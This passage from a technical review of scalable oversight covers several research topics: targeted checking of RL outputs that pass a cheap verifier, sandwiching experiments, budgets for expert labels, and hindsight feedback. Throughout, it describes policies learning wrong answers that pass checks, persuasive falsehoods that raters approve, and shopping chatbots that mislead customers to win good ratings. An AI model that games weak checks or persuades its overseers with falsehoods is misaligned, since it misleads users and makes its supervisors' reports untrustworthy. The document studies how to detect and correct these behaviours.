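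They prove that their ordering leaves the smallest total push on accepted errors, given some assumptions. The theorem covers one update from a fixed policy, so it does not guarantee the best result after many updates. It compares only methods that check whole groups, select them by the number of passes, and give every caught error the same reward. A method that reads the outputs might do better. The proof also requires that a check never becomes more valuable as the number of passes grows. In the simplest case, where a group's passes are either all correct or all wrong, this holds if the share of all-wrong groups does not rise with the number of passes.

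Li and colleagues tested the last assumption by comparing the ordering with the best possible one on 72 combinations of sampled outputs and settings, using two measures of success. The ordering was optimal in 123 of the 144 cases and very close in the others. But the assumption can fail once errors become common. In LeetCode runs where errors spread, the share of errors that were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to more than 80%. The groups with the fewest passes then contained no more errors than groups picked at random.

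Human raters could cause a related problem. If a policy always gives the same persuasive wrong answer to some question, and raters always approve it, every output in the group passes. GRPO then neither reinforces nor discourages the answer, because all the advantages are zero. The ordering puts that group last, so the developers may never check it.

### Results on two programming tasks

In the LeetCode task, a model with 4 billion parameters writes programs to solve coding problems, and the cheap test accepts some programs that fail the full set of tests. In Countdown-Code, a model with 3 billion parameters must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the cheap test also accepts some wrong solutions. Li and colleagues started both models from checkpoints where about a quarter of the outputs were wrong but passed the cheap test, then trained for 40 steps with 256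 outputs per step.

The table shows the results on LeetCode. The budget is the fraction of passes checked, and the last column gives accepted errors as a share of all outputs in the final ten steps.

| Which passes they checked | Budget | Reward for a caught error | Runs | Accepted errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 1 | 53.4% |
| Single outputs at random | 33% | 2b − a | 3 | 45.6–55.8% |
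| Whole groups in random order | 33% | 2b − a | 3 | 36.3–51.7% |
| Fewest passes first | 33% | 2b − a | 3 | 0.0–0.2% |
| Fewest passes first | 20% | 2b − a | 2 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Fewest passes first | 10% | 2b − a | 2 | 40.2–45.0% |
| All | 100% | b | 3 | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | 100% | 2b − a | 3 | 0.0% |

With the reflected penalty and a one-third budget, the choice of which groups to check decided the outcome. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first removed almost all accepted errors within about ten steps and needed only 53% as many checks as random order. This was partly because more of its checks found an error, 55–63% in the first five steps compared with 44–46% in random order. That difference is modest, and the rest of the advantage presumably comes from catching the errors that training was reinforcing most.

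The reward for a caught error mattered just as much. Even checking every pass left a fifth of the outputs as accepted errors in one run with the ordinary failure reward. When the researchers instead checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, 46.4% of the outputs at the end were accepted errors with the ordinary failure reward, no better than with eight random groups, compared with 0.04% with the reflected penalty.

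Even the successful runs used a lot of checks. At the one-third budget, choosing groups with the fewest passes first took about 1,350 checks for 10,240 outputs, or 13%. At the 20% budget, about 8% of outputs were checked. At 10%, there were too few checked groups to outweigh the reinforcement of unchecked errors. A much heavier penalty at the 10% budget helped only for a while. Accepted errors fell to about 2% by the middle of the run, rose to 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten steps when training continued. In one run, the researchers instead multiplied the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1, after GRPO's division. This removed the errors with a third as many checks as the one-third budget had used.

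Starting checks late also seems to make accepted errors harder to reduce. The runs in the table began at step 80 of an unchecked run. In a single trial that began at step 120, a 20% budget with the fewest passes first still left accepted errors at 31%.

Removing accepted errors didn't detectably improve accuracy on problems the models had not seen in training. On these problems, accepted errors made up 49–62% of outputs after checks in random order and at most 0.3% after checking the fewest passes first. The policy had mostly replaced wrong programs that passed the routine test with wrong programs that failed it. This is still useful because the routine score can be trusted again.

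From each run's starting state, the researchers calculated whether the total push on accepted errors would be positive or negative under the planned checks. The sign correctly predicted whether errors would persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded a prediction in advance. The size of the push was a worse guide. They designed a more elaborate rule that pushed harder against errors by this measure, but in the trial from step 120 it left more errors (48%) than the simple ordering did.

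### Unbiased corrections and their cost

Developers could instead choose groups at random and give each result more weight, as in inverse-propensity weighting. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman studied this approach for coding agents in a blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch* (2026). According to Li and colleagues, the study used recorded attempts, without training a policy, to measure how accurately partial checks could recover the training signal of a full check.

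One of their methods corrects the advantages directly. If a group has a probability q of being checked, a checked group's advantages become

cheap advantage + (full-check advantage − cheap advantage)/q,

and an unchecked group keeps its cheap advantages. In the group with four wrong memos, the cheap advantage of each error is +0.94 and the full-check advantage, with the reflected penalty, is −0.94. With q at 25%, each error gets about −6.5 if the developers check the group and +0.94 otherwise, which averages −0.94. The expected update is therefore the same as if they checked everything. Sakib and colleagues prefer to check groups with more passes, the opposite of the ordering above, because they want a precise estimate and Li and colleagues want the strongest push against errors.

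Li and colleagues trained policies with this method and with inverse-propensity weighting of single rewards. On Countdown-Code, with a 28% budget, both methods reduced accepted errors, but the policies solved fewer held-out problems.

| Method on Countdown-Code | Accepted errors at the end | Held-out accuracy, compared with fewest passes first |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | under 1% | baseline |
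| Every pass checked | under 2% | within about 2 points |
| Single outputs at random, weighted rewards | under 1% | 6.1–11.8 points lower |
| Random groups, weighted advantages | 0.4–2.2% | 8.0–11.5 points lower |
| Weighted advantages, more checks for groups with few passes (one run) | 0.3% | 1.2 points lower |
| Random groups, fixed reflected penalty (one run) | 50.1% | 5.3 points lower |

Weighted advantages have the same expected update as a full check, but the full check reduced accuracy little or not at all. The accuracy lost with weighted advantages must therefore come from the randomness of the estimate, including how the method distributes the checks. Giving more checks to groups with few passes recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss. On LeetCode, they found no detectable loss of accuracy from weighted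 advantages, although accuracy there had barely changed even when errors were widespread. In one LeetCode run, weighted advantages also brought accepted errors below 1% at a 10% budget, where the reflected penalty alone had failed.

Weighting the rewards works badly with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. On Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2, so the reflected penalty is −0.8. At a check rate of 28%, the weighted reward for a caught error is about −5.9. If a check catches one error in a group with four errors and four failures, the caught error gets an advantage of −2.42, close to the lowest possible, while the other three errors still get +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible check outcomes, the four errors' advantages sum to roughly zero. When training used both the weighting and the division, accepted errors stayed at 19%. The runs in the table avoided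 this problem by leaving out the division.

### Labelling where the scores would differ most

The number of passes is a rough guide to where a check would help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict the benefit directly. Their policy solves mathematics problems, and its score rewards agreement with its own most common answer, as in TraPO. For any problem, they calculate the advantages of all the outputs twice, once from the majority answer and once from the true answer. The distance between the two sets measures how far the score would mislead training, and is zero if the majority answer is right.

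Developers can't calculate this distance without the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. Two small networks examine features such as the policy's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their lengths. One network estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the problems it rates most reliable keep their existing scores without a check. The other estimates the distance for the remaining problems. CARE gets true answers for those with the largest predicted distances, up to the budget, and drops the rest from training.

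The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for models of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Problems with true answers | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, with the largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
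| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling randomly chosen problems was no better than labelling none. CARE did better even than a selection based on the true distances, apparently because of how it treats the 80% of problems left unlabelled. The rival methods trained on all of these, including those where the majority was wrong, and they improved when the researchers dropped all the unlabelled problems.

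Dropping unchecked episodes can also do harm. On Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues trained one policy only on the groups they had checked. Accepted errors disappeared, but the outputs grew much longer, and 34% of held-out answers contained no result, almost always because they reached the length limit.

They also tested the selection criterion behind CARE, using true labels to rank the groups. It matched their own method with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups with nothing to correct. Developers can't do this in practice because they would need the results of the checks to decide where to check, but the test suggests that better predictions could eliminate about half the checks.

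Checking outputs against CARE's labels also takes less work than expert review, because one true answer is enough to grade every output for a problem, while a lawyer has to read each memo.

### Why do random checks work in some studies and fail in others?

Random checking did not work on LeetCode at a one-third budget. But Wang and colleagues found it about as effective per check as targeted checking in the experiment on fines, and Moya and colleagues needed to check only a random quarter of accepted outputs. The studies differ in several ways.

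| Study | Starting point | What a failed check does | Random checks | Outcome of random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 25% accepted errors | Gives the output a fixed reward of 2b − a | 28–33% of passes | Errors spread |
| Wang and colleagues | About 10% of outputs above the tolerance | Imposes a fine in proportion to the unearned score | 2–20% of outputs | Better answers at 5% and above |
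| Moya and colleagues | About 39% accepted errors | Adds a separate correction to the policy's parameters | 25% of passes | Errors fall to 4.4% |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | Majority answers that are often wrong | Replaces the majority answer with the true one | 20% of problems | No clear gain |

The size of the penalty accounts for much of the difference. In a group whose passes are all wrong, the reflected penalty changes each error's advantage from +A to −A. If developers check whole groups with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which stays positive until p reaches 50%. At a one-third budget, it is still about a third of A. The deterrence condition gives the same threshold, because under a reflected penalty a caught error loses exactly as much as an uncaught one gains. A heavier penalty doesn't help in such a group, since GRPO's normalization cancels the increase. Checking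 groups with the fewest passes first avoids the threshold, because it always checks the groups where A is largest and leaves unchecked those where A is small.

The fines in the other experiment were large enough to make unearned score unprofitable. Each extra unit above the tolerance gained 1 if it escaped a check and lost the fine F if it didn't, for an average of (1 − p) − pF at check rate p. Wang and colleagues set pF to 1, so the average was −p, a slight loss at every check rate. Their training method, RLOO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so heavy fines kept their full size. Li and colleagues' weighted corrections also grow as checks become rarer, and they too suppressed errors when outputs were selected at random.

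This suggests that random checks fail when the penalty is too small for the check rate, and that raising the penalty fixes this but adds noise. The noise could explain both the lost accuracy on Countdown-Code and the weak results of rare, severe fines. But the calculation for GRPO assumes groups in which every pass is wrong, and most real batches also contain groups with some correct passes. The explanation remains a conjecture because no study has changed the penalty, the task and the update rule one at a time.

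The type of score may also matter. Reward models give graded scores, so a random check in the experiment on fines replaced an approximate score with a better one even when it led to no fine. On LeetCode, by contrast, a check that finds a correct program changes nothing. The experiments also targeted checks differently. Wang and colleagues chose single outputs on which two reward models disagreed, and such disagreement may be a weaker guide than the number of passes. Their comparison was also imprecise.

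Moya and colleagues had an easier task. It had only one obvious way to cheat, and their model already answered correctly about 30% of the time, so training had correct answers to reinforce. Their correction also acts separately from the reward, so developers can set its strength regardless of the 50% threshold. When Li and colleagues tried the correction on Countdown-Code with random checks at a rate of 28%, the original version ruined the policy in a single step. An adapted version let accepted errors rise to 65%, and a simpler version without projection left them at 15%. These are single runs of a modified method, but they show that checking a quarter of outputs is not always enough.

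Random checks still have the clear advantage of measuring the error rate. Checking the fewest passes first gives many outputs no chance of being checked, so no weighting of the results can recover the overall rate. Li and colleagues could see that errors had disappeared only because they ran the accurate test on every output for measurement. Developers with expensive checks would need to set some aside for a random sample.

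The researchers acknowledge that they limited the number of checks by choice, since they could have run their accurate test on every output. They have not tried models larger than 4 billion parameters, runs longer than 40 steps, or checks that are expensive or sometimes wrong. They assume that the check is reliable and warn that training would push the policy towards any errors the check misses. False alarms would also do harm. If an expert wrongly failed a correct memo, the reflected penalty would rank it below every sloppy memo in its group.

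## How few expert judgements are enough?

Li and colleagues could run their accurate test as often as they liked. Developers who rely on specialists' judgements have to decide how many to buy and how to use each one. Several experiments have measured how much quality drops when there are fewer expert judgements.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching experiments in March 2021. The model's ability is sandwiched between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who grade the result. In Cotra's examples, people who can't program supervise a model that writes code, and people fluent in only one language supervise one that translates. Because the experts take no part in the supervision, their verdict can show whether the model has improved or only become more convincing to its supervisors.

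Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the rules in more detail. The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts grade the model only after the non-experts have adjusted it until they are satisfied. If the grades are poor, the researchers revise the method and start again. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) divides the work the same way in a study of software planning. Users supervise a model as it writes the requirements for a program they can't fully specify themselves, and the expert only evaluates the finished document.

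Under these rules, developers use expert judgements only to evaluate a method, never in training. A rare expensive check deliberately breaks the rules by feeding a few expert judgements into training, as in semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore use sandwiching to estimate how far they can get without training on expert labels, and compare that with what they gain by adding some.

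### Objections to Cotra's draft

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky objected to trying to shape the model's behaviour from outside without examining how it works inside. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, had evidently learned a lot about medicine, and he wanted researchers to find that knowledge inside the network and make the model use it. Cotra was also interested in this approach but doubted that tools for inspecting networks would still work when a model uses concepts that people don't have.

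Yudkowsky also thought sandwiching was more ambitious than it looked, because it asks a model to do better than the feedback it learns from. Some answers fool people, and a capable system searching for answers they like may find them. He thought researchers could possibly test whether a method avoids fooling people who are easy to fool, while the model is still too weak to fool the experts. He added that they must not try too many times or use too capable a model. The number of attempts matters because each revision after a bad grade also selects for methods that happen to please the experts. Cotra replied that her proposal had room for both this work and work on making supervisors harder to fool. She had emphasised the latter because the problem is concrete and progress on it is easy to recognise.

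Hubinger worried that effort would be wasted, because getting a model to give good medical advice takes a lot of engineering that has little to do with making it try to help. He would rather have asked researchers to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that asking for honesty would attract work on errors people can already spot, whereas the interesting case is a model that adds to what its supervisors know. Hubinger said he hadn't considered this and was now more convinced, though he still expected a good deal of useless product engineering.

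### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people to answer four-option multiple-choice questions. Five of them worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used. A QuALITY story takes 15–30 minutes to read, but the participants had five minutes per question. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model, which had the full story but often made mistakes. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

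| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, and closed roughly 40% of the gap between the model's best score and the experts'. The researchers excluded one participant per task who had scored 84% or 89% unaided, because sandwiching requires supervisors who know less than the model. They also departed from this design by showing participants the right answer after each question. This probably made little difference, because accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and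 second halves.

Participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, but they still accepted some confident falsehoods. When the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the MMLU questions and 12% of the QuALITY questions. Nobody trained the model on these participants' verdicts, so it had no chance to learn which falsehoods they would accept. The experiment shows that people can get good answers from a flawed assistant, but it doesn't show that their approval would be a safe reward.

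### Expert grades for short stories

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used expert judgements in training and counted them. The two policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned the first experiment in an AI alignment research project. In both cases the gold reward came from a stronger language model, a version of Claude Opus, which acted as the expert by writing a critique and giving a score out of 100. No human expert took part. The approval proxy was the same model as the policy, prompted to grade.

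To find the best achievable result, they first trained each policy on the expert's score for every output. This took about 150,000 graded stories, judging from the ratios they report, and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then expressed every other result as a share of this gap:

(score reached − starting score) / (score with full expert training − starting score).

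Recovering 35% of the gap for stories, for example, means an improvement of about 14 points.

Training on the proxy alone raised the expert's scores at first, then lowered them, a decline known as over-optimization. The proxy recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans. Even these figures depended on the expert, because the researchers had it grade the policy every 50–100 training steps and kept the last version before the scores fell.

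Their cheaper method leaves the proxy's parameters alone and improves its grading instructions, which is a form of in-context learning. For stories it works as follows:

1. The expert grades new stories from the current policy.
2. A strong model turns ten of the gradings into a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. It writes 20 such rubrics, and the researchers keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 graded stories.
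3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores.
4. The expert grades about 100 new stories. If the average has fallen by less than one standard deviation, training continues. Otherwise the researchers return to the first step.

They used the fourth step to judge over-optimization during the run. They found the decline hard to reverse, so it was worth paying to catch it early. Repeated gradings of one story differed by 4–5 points, but averaging 100 grades reduces this noise to about half a point, not counting real differences between stories.

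With about 3,000 expert grades, a fiftieth of the full number, the method recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories. Almost all the improvement came after the first new set of rubrics, and later ones hardly helped. For plans it also recovered about 35%, no better than the plain proxy's 39%.

Most of the expert grades went into choosing rubrics and watching for over-optimization, while each rubric drew on only ten. This makes it harder to separate measuring a method from training with it. When developers use a grade to decide when to stop training, the grade never appears in a reward, but it still affects which policy they end up with.

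Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and added new gradings every few hundred steps.

| Use of the expert's grades | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only to stop training on the plain proxy | 8% | 39% |
| To write and choose rubrics | up to 35%, with 1/50 of the grades | about 35%, with 1/30 |
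| To fine-tune the proxy, smaller batches | about 80%, with as few as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| To fine-tune the proxy, large batches | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

Even with these reductions, the expert still grades stories fairly often. The policy wrote 64 stories per training step. In the fine-tuning runs that used the fewest expert grades, the expert graded 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps, or nearly five per 100 training stories. With large batches, it graded about 20 per 100. This range is similar to that in Wang and colleagues' experiment on fines, which checked between 2% and 20% of outputs.

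The written critiques mattered a great deal. A proxy that learned only from scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps in every round, even with as many gradings as in the large batches. A proxy that learned only from critiques did as well as one that had both. A score of 62 doesn't show what is wrong with a story, while a complaint about a clichéd ending does, and it also applies to other stories with clichéd endings. Experts who have already read an output carefully could make their work more useful by writing down their reasons.

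The proxy also needed many gradings at first and newer ones later. Fine-tuning it on only a few made it agree less with the expert, so Ye and Benton recommend a large initial batch. When they restarted training from the original policy, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not. This supports Christiano's argument that developers can't collect all their labels in advance. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

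### A few good labels or many poor ones?

Cheap labels also cost money, which then can't be spent on expert labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on questions with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, first on poor labels from a much smaller model and then on good labels from the answer key. They set notional prices of $1 for a good label and 10 cents for a poor one.

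| Budget | Best purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | Poor labels only | 60% |
| $65 | Poor labels only | 70% |
| $257 | About 1,200 poor and 135 good | 77% |
| $1,025 | About 420 poor and 980 good | 82% |
| $4,097 | Good labels only | 87% |

(The numbers of labels follow from shares that the researchers rounded to the nearest tenth, so they are approximate.)

A very small budget buys either a few dozen good labels, which are too few to teach the model the task, or several hundred poor ones, which teach it part of the task. Once the model has learned what it can from poor labels, more of them add little, and good labels become the better purchase. With $257, the best split is roughly half on each kind. With $1,025, only about 4% should go to poor labels, and with a large enough budget they aren't worth buying.

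How much extra judgements help depends on whether their errors cancel out. Suppose nine people each judge a claim correctly 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will then be right about 95% of the time. If all nine get the same quarter of the claims wrong, the vote will be right only 75% of the time, and asking 900 people who make the same mistakes won't improve it. The votes in the 2022 experiment may show both patterns. Among people without the model, voting added about nine points on MMLU, where different people know different things, but only about one point on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the story. With only 100 questions per task, the difference could partly be chance.

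The poor labels in Mallen and Belrose came from a model that hadn't been trained to persuade anyone. A policy trained on approval tends to produce errors that many raters share, so expert labels should become worth buying sooner in that setting.

The number of good labels needed also depends on how much the model already knows. Mallen and Belrose found that a few dozen or a few hundred examples often improved answers to unrelated questions. They conclude that the labels only have to draw out knowledge the model already has. Between 256 and 1,024 good labels drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew about MMLU, but did not work reliably for the 8-billion model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a two-option version of MMLU with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. Ten labels are unlikely to be enough when the model doesn't know the answers.

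### What does expert time cost?

Few studies give real prices, but in the 2022 experiment Surge AI paid at least $20 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute judgement of a QuALITY question costs $1.67, and reading the whole story costs $5 to $10. The same rate can apply to both because an expert on this task is just someone with time to read the story. A budget of $1,000 pays for 50 hours.

| How to spend $1,000 | Labels | Right | Wrong |
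|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgements without the model | 600 | 292 | 308 |
| Quick judgements with the model | 600 | 461 | 139 |
| Full readings | 133 | 124 | 9 |
| Half on quick judgements with the model, half on full readings | 367 | 293 | 74 |

The figures use the accuracies from the experiment and slightly overstate the accuracy of the full readings, because the published 93.5% comes from a team of readers. Helping the quick judges gives the most correct labels for the money. It also gives 139 wrong ones, and if those errors share a pattern, a policy trained on them will learn it. The 67 full readings in the mix can correct such a pattern, while the 300 quick judgements cover far more questions than full readings would for the same $500. The table can't show which option trains the best model, so that has to be tested.

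*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) writes this kind of budget as a constraint,

ρ × n + m ≤ B,

where m is the number of cases with only a cheap preference judgement, which costs 1, and n is the number with both the preference and the true outcome, which costs ρ. Here a full reading costs about 4.5 times as much as a quick judgement. Experts may also differ in price. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) treats the choice of expert as part of the problem and looks for the assignment of questions to experts that gives the best fine-tuned model within the budget.

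We can use the same hourly rate to estimate what the story experiment would have cost with human graders. A 1,000-word story takes 3–6 minutes to read at the speed above, so suppose a grader needs 20 minutes per story, including the critique.

| Expert grades | Gap recovered | Hours | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | up to 35% | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| 7,500 | about 80% | 2,500 | $50,000 |
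| 50,000 | 100% | 16,700 | $333,000 |
| 150,000 | 100% (full expert training) | 50,000 | $1,000,000 |

Twenty dollars is a minimum rate for general contract work, and a specialist might cost five or ten times as much. Grading would also slow training. If one person graded 100 stories after every 50 training steps, each round would pause the run for about 33 hours of work, or most of a working week.

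### Making expert labels go further

Developers can use a few good labels to correct a large set of poor ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label comparisons between pairs of texts, then trained a reward model on those labels. They kept the labels that the reward model's scores strongly supported and automatically reversed those that the scores strongly contradicted. People relabelled some of the doubtful pairs in between, and the researchers left many of the others out of the next round of training. They repeated the process several times.

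The human labels came from the original datasets, so ordinary annotators took the place of experts in this experiment. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's output to the same model's output before this training.

| Source of the labels | Chat replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
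| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Random relabelling did so little because most of the labels it replaced were already right. GPT-4o's judgement differed from people's on about 25% of the chat comparisons, so relabelling a random 6% corrects only about 1.5% of the labels. Even if every human label corrected an error, the share of right labels would rise only from about 75% to 81%. But the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, so more than half of that gain must have come from the model generalising to pairs that no person had relabelled.

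This inference depended on how the researchers treated the data. They repeated each human label several times so that the many AI labels wouldn't outweigh it, and they dropped uncertain pairs. In a test with neither step, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on chat replies only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when they used both.

The method finds labels that conflict with the AI labeller's general pattern. If the labeller consistently prefers confident falsehoods, the reward model will learn that preference and its predictions will match the wrong labels, so few of them will go to people for checking. To guard against broad misalignment, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample, less than 0.1% of the data, from the pairs on which the reward model is most confident. They found no serious disagreement in their experiments, but a sample that small could easily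 miss a rare kind of persuasive error.

Other methods use existing expert labels to label more data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 original labels and uses it to label a much larger dataset. On chat replies, this worked better than using 1,000 original labels alone but not as well as using 2,500, so it reduced the number of original labels needed by a factor of between two and five.

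Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a set of high-quality comparisons to decide how much each training example should count. They train a reward model with every example weighted equally, then calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors on those comparisons. They raise the weights of helpful examples, lower those of harmful ones, and repeat. Adding 110,000 labels from a Gemini model to 45,000 human labels made the reward model worse when all the labels had equal weight, but the model trained on the mixture with learned weights did best.

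They also tested whether good labels are more useful as training data or as a standard for judging other data. They used up to 6,796 high-quality comparisons on science, mathematics and programming alongside 33,000 ordinary ones. For every amount of high-quality data they tried, setting aside 250 of those comparisons to determine the weights and training on the rest gave a lower error on new comparisons than training on all the data. Developers with a few thousand expert judgements could probably benefit from holding back a few hundred in the same way.

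The reported number of expert labels can be too low because studies also use true answers for other purposes. Driss and colleagues used another 100 examples to decide when to stop training. *Trust Functions* (2026) filters cheap labels by how far a model should trust them. Its experiments on world knowledge used true answers to decide how many labels to keep, though not which ones. Developers who need expert judgements for such decisions have to pay for them too.

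These methods for spreading labels all used fixed collections of text. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to produce outputs that the corrected scorer misjudges. Only the story and plan experiments tested expert labels in that setting, and they needed thousands of grades, whereas 250 or 500 had been useful on fixed data.

### Taste and fact

The experiments cover exam and reading questions, chat replies, summaries, short stories and research plans. For the stories, the expert's opinion defines success. The instructions to Claude Opus describe a critic who dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so a policy that recovers the whole gap has learned to satisfy that critic. Another critic might prefer the earlier stories and not be wrong. For stories, then, the expert's score is also a form of approval, though from a better and more expensive judge.

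An expert can be wrong about a fact, as when a doctor approves an incorrect dose. Recovering 100% of the gap would then mean only that the policy had learned to match the doctor's verdicts, including the mistakes. Research plans are partly a matter of opinion and partly a matter of fact, since the expert's score reflects a view of what is worth trying, but someone could run the experiment to find out whether it works.

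A proxy may also need fewer expert examples to learn taste than to learn factual accuracy. A critic's dislike of clichéd endings applies to thousands of stories, and the proxy can apply it by reading the story alone. A lawyer who finds an invented court case in a memo can teach the proxy to flag unfamiliar cases, but somebody still has to look up the next one to see whether it exists.

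## Can delayed outcomes and real-world results serve as the check?

For some questions, developers can wait and see what happens instead of asking an expert. A bad argument may persuade an expert that a forecast of dry weather is right, but it can't change whether it rains. Results can also show that experts were wrong, as when a doctor approves a treatment and the patients get worse.

Real-world results are imperfect checks because they arrive late, depend partly on luck and have many causes besides the policy's output. Developers usually see these results only for advice that somebody followed, and a policy can sometimes influence the result that determines its reward.

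### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given before and after the consequences of advice are known. The researchers trained shopping chatbots in an artificial marketplace. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible utility was 1.

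A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. In one version, it judged them immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers call the second version hindsight simulation.

A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. When it was trained on feedback given with hindsight, its rating was 0.41, but its utility rose to 0.18. The researchers then had 200 people use two versions of another chatbot, one trained on each kind of feedback.

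| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

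The outcomes in training were simulated, which made them fast and cheap. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. But the chatbot could exploit such errors in another way. If the simulation wrongly assumed that refurbished laptops never fail, training would reward the chatbot for recommending them, and only results from real laptops could correct the mistake.

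### Delay

If a training step takes ten minutes, a result that takes a month arrives more than 4,000 steps later. The run in Wang and colleagues' experiment on fines lasted 600 steps. Developers can still use late results to retrain a scorer, but those results show the errors of an earlier version of the policy.

Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by stopping early. Suppose each week's consequences count γ times as much as the previous week's. An evaluator who sees the first N + 1 weeks can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. If γ is 0.9, the evaluator needs to see 29 weeks to bring that limit below 5%.

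Some developers shorten the wait by choosing questions that resolve quickly. Many of the training questions in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) resolve within three to seven days. Reinforcement learning used 680 questions, five per update. Questions that resolve this quickly keep the results recent, but they test the policy only on what can happen in a week.

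Another solution is to ask about events that have already happened but that the model hasn't learned about. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They picked a date before each question closed and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model output a probability, and the training program could reward it immediately because the outcome was already known.

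Turtel and colleagues took the questions in chronological order and used each only once. When a model saw questions again, it memorized the answers and overfitted severely. Each outcome therefore supports only one round of training, so developers need a steady supply of new ones. The researchers added 100,000 automatically generated questions, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to produce such questions from daily news.

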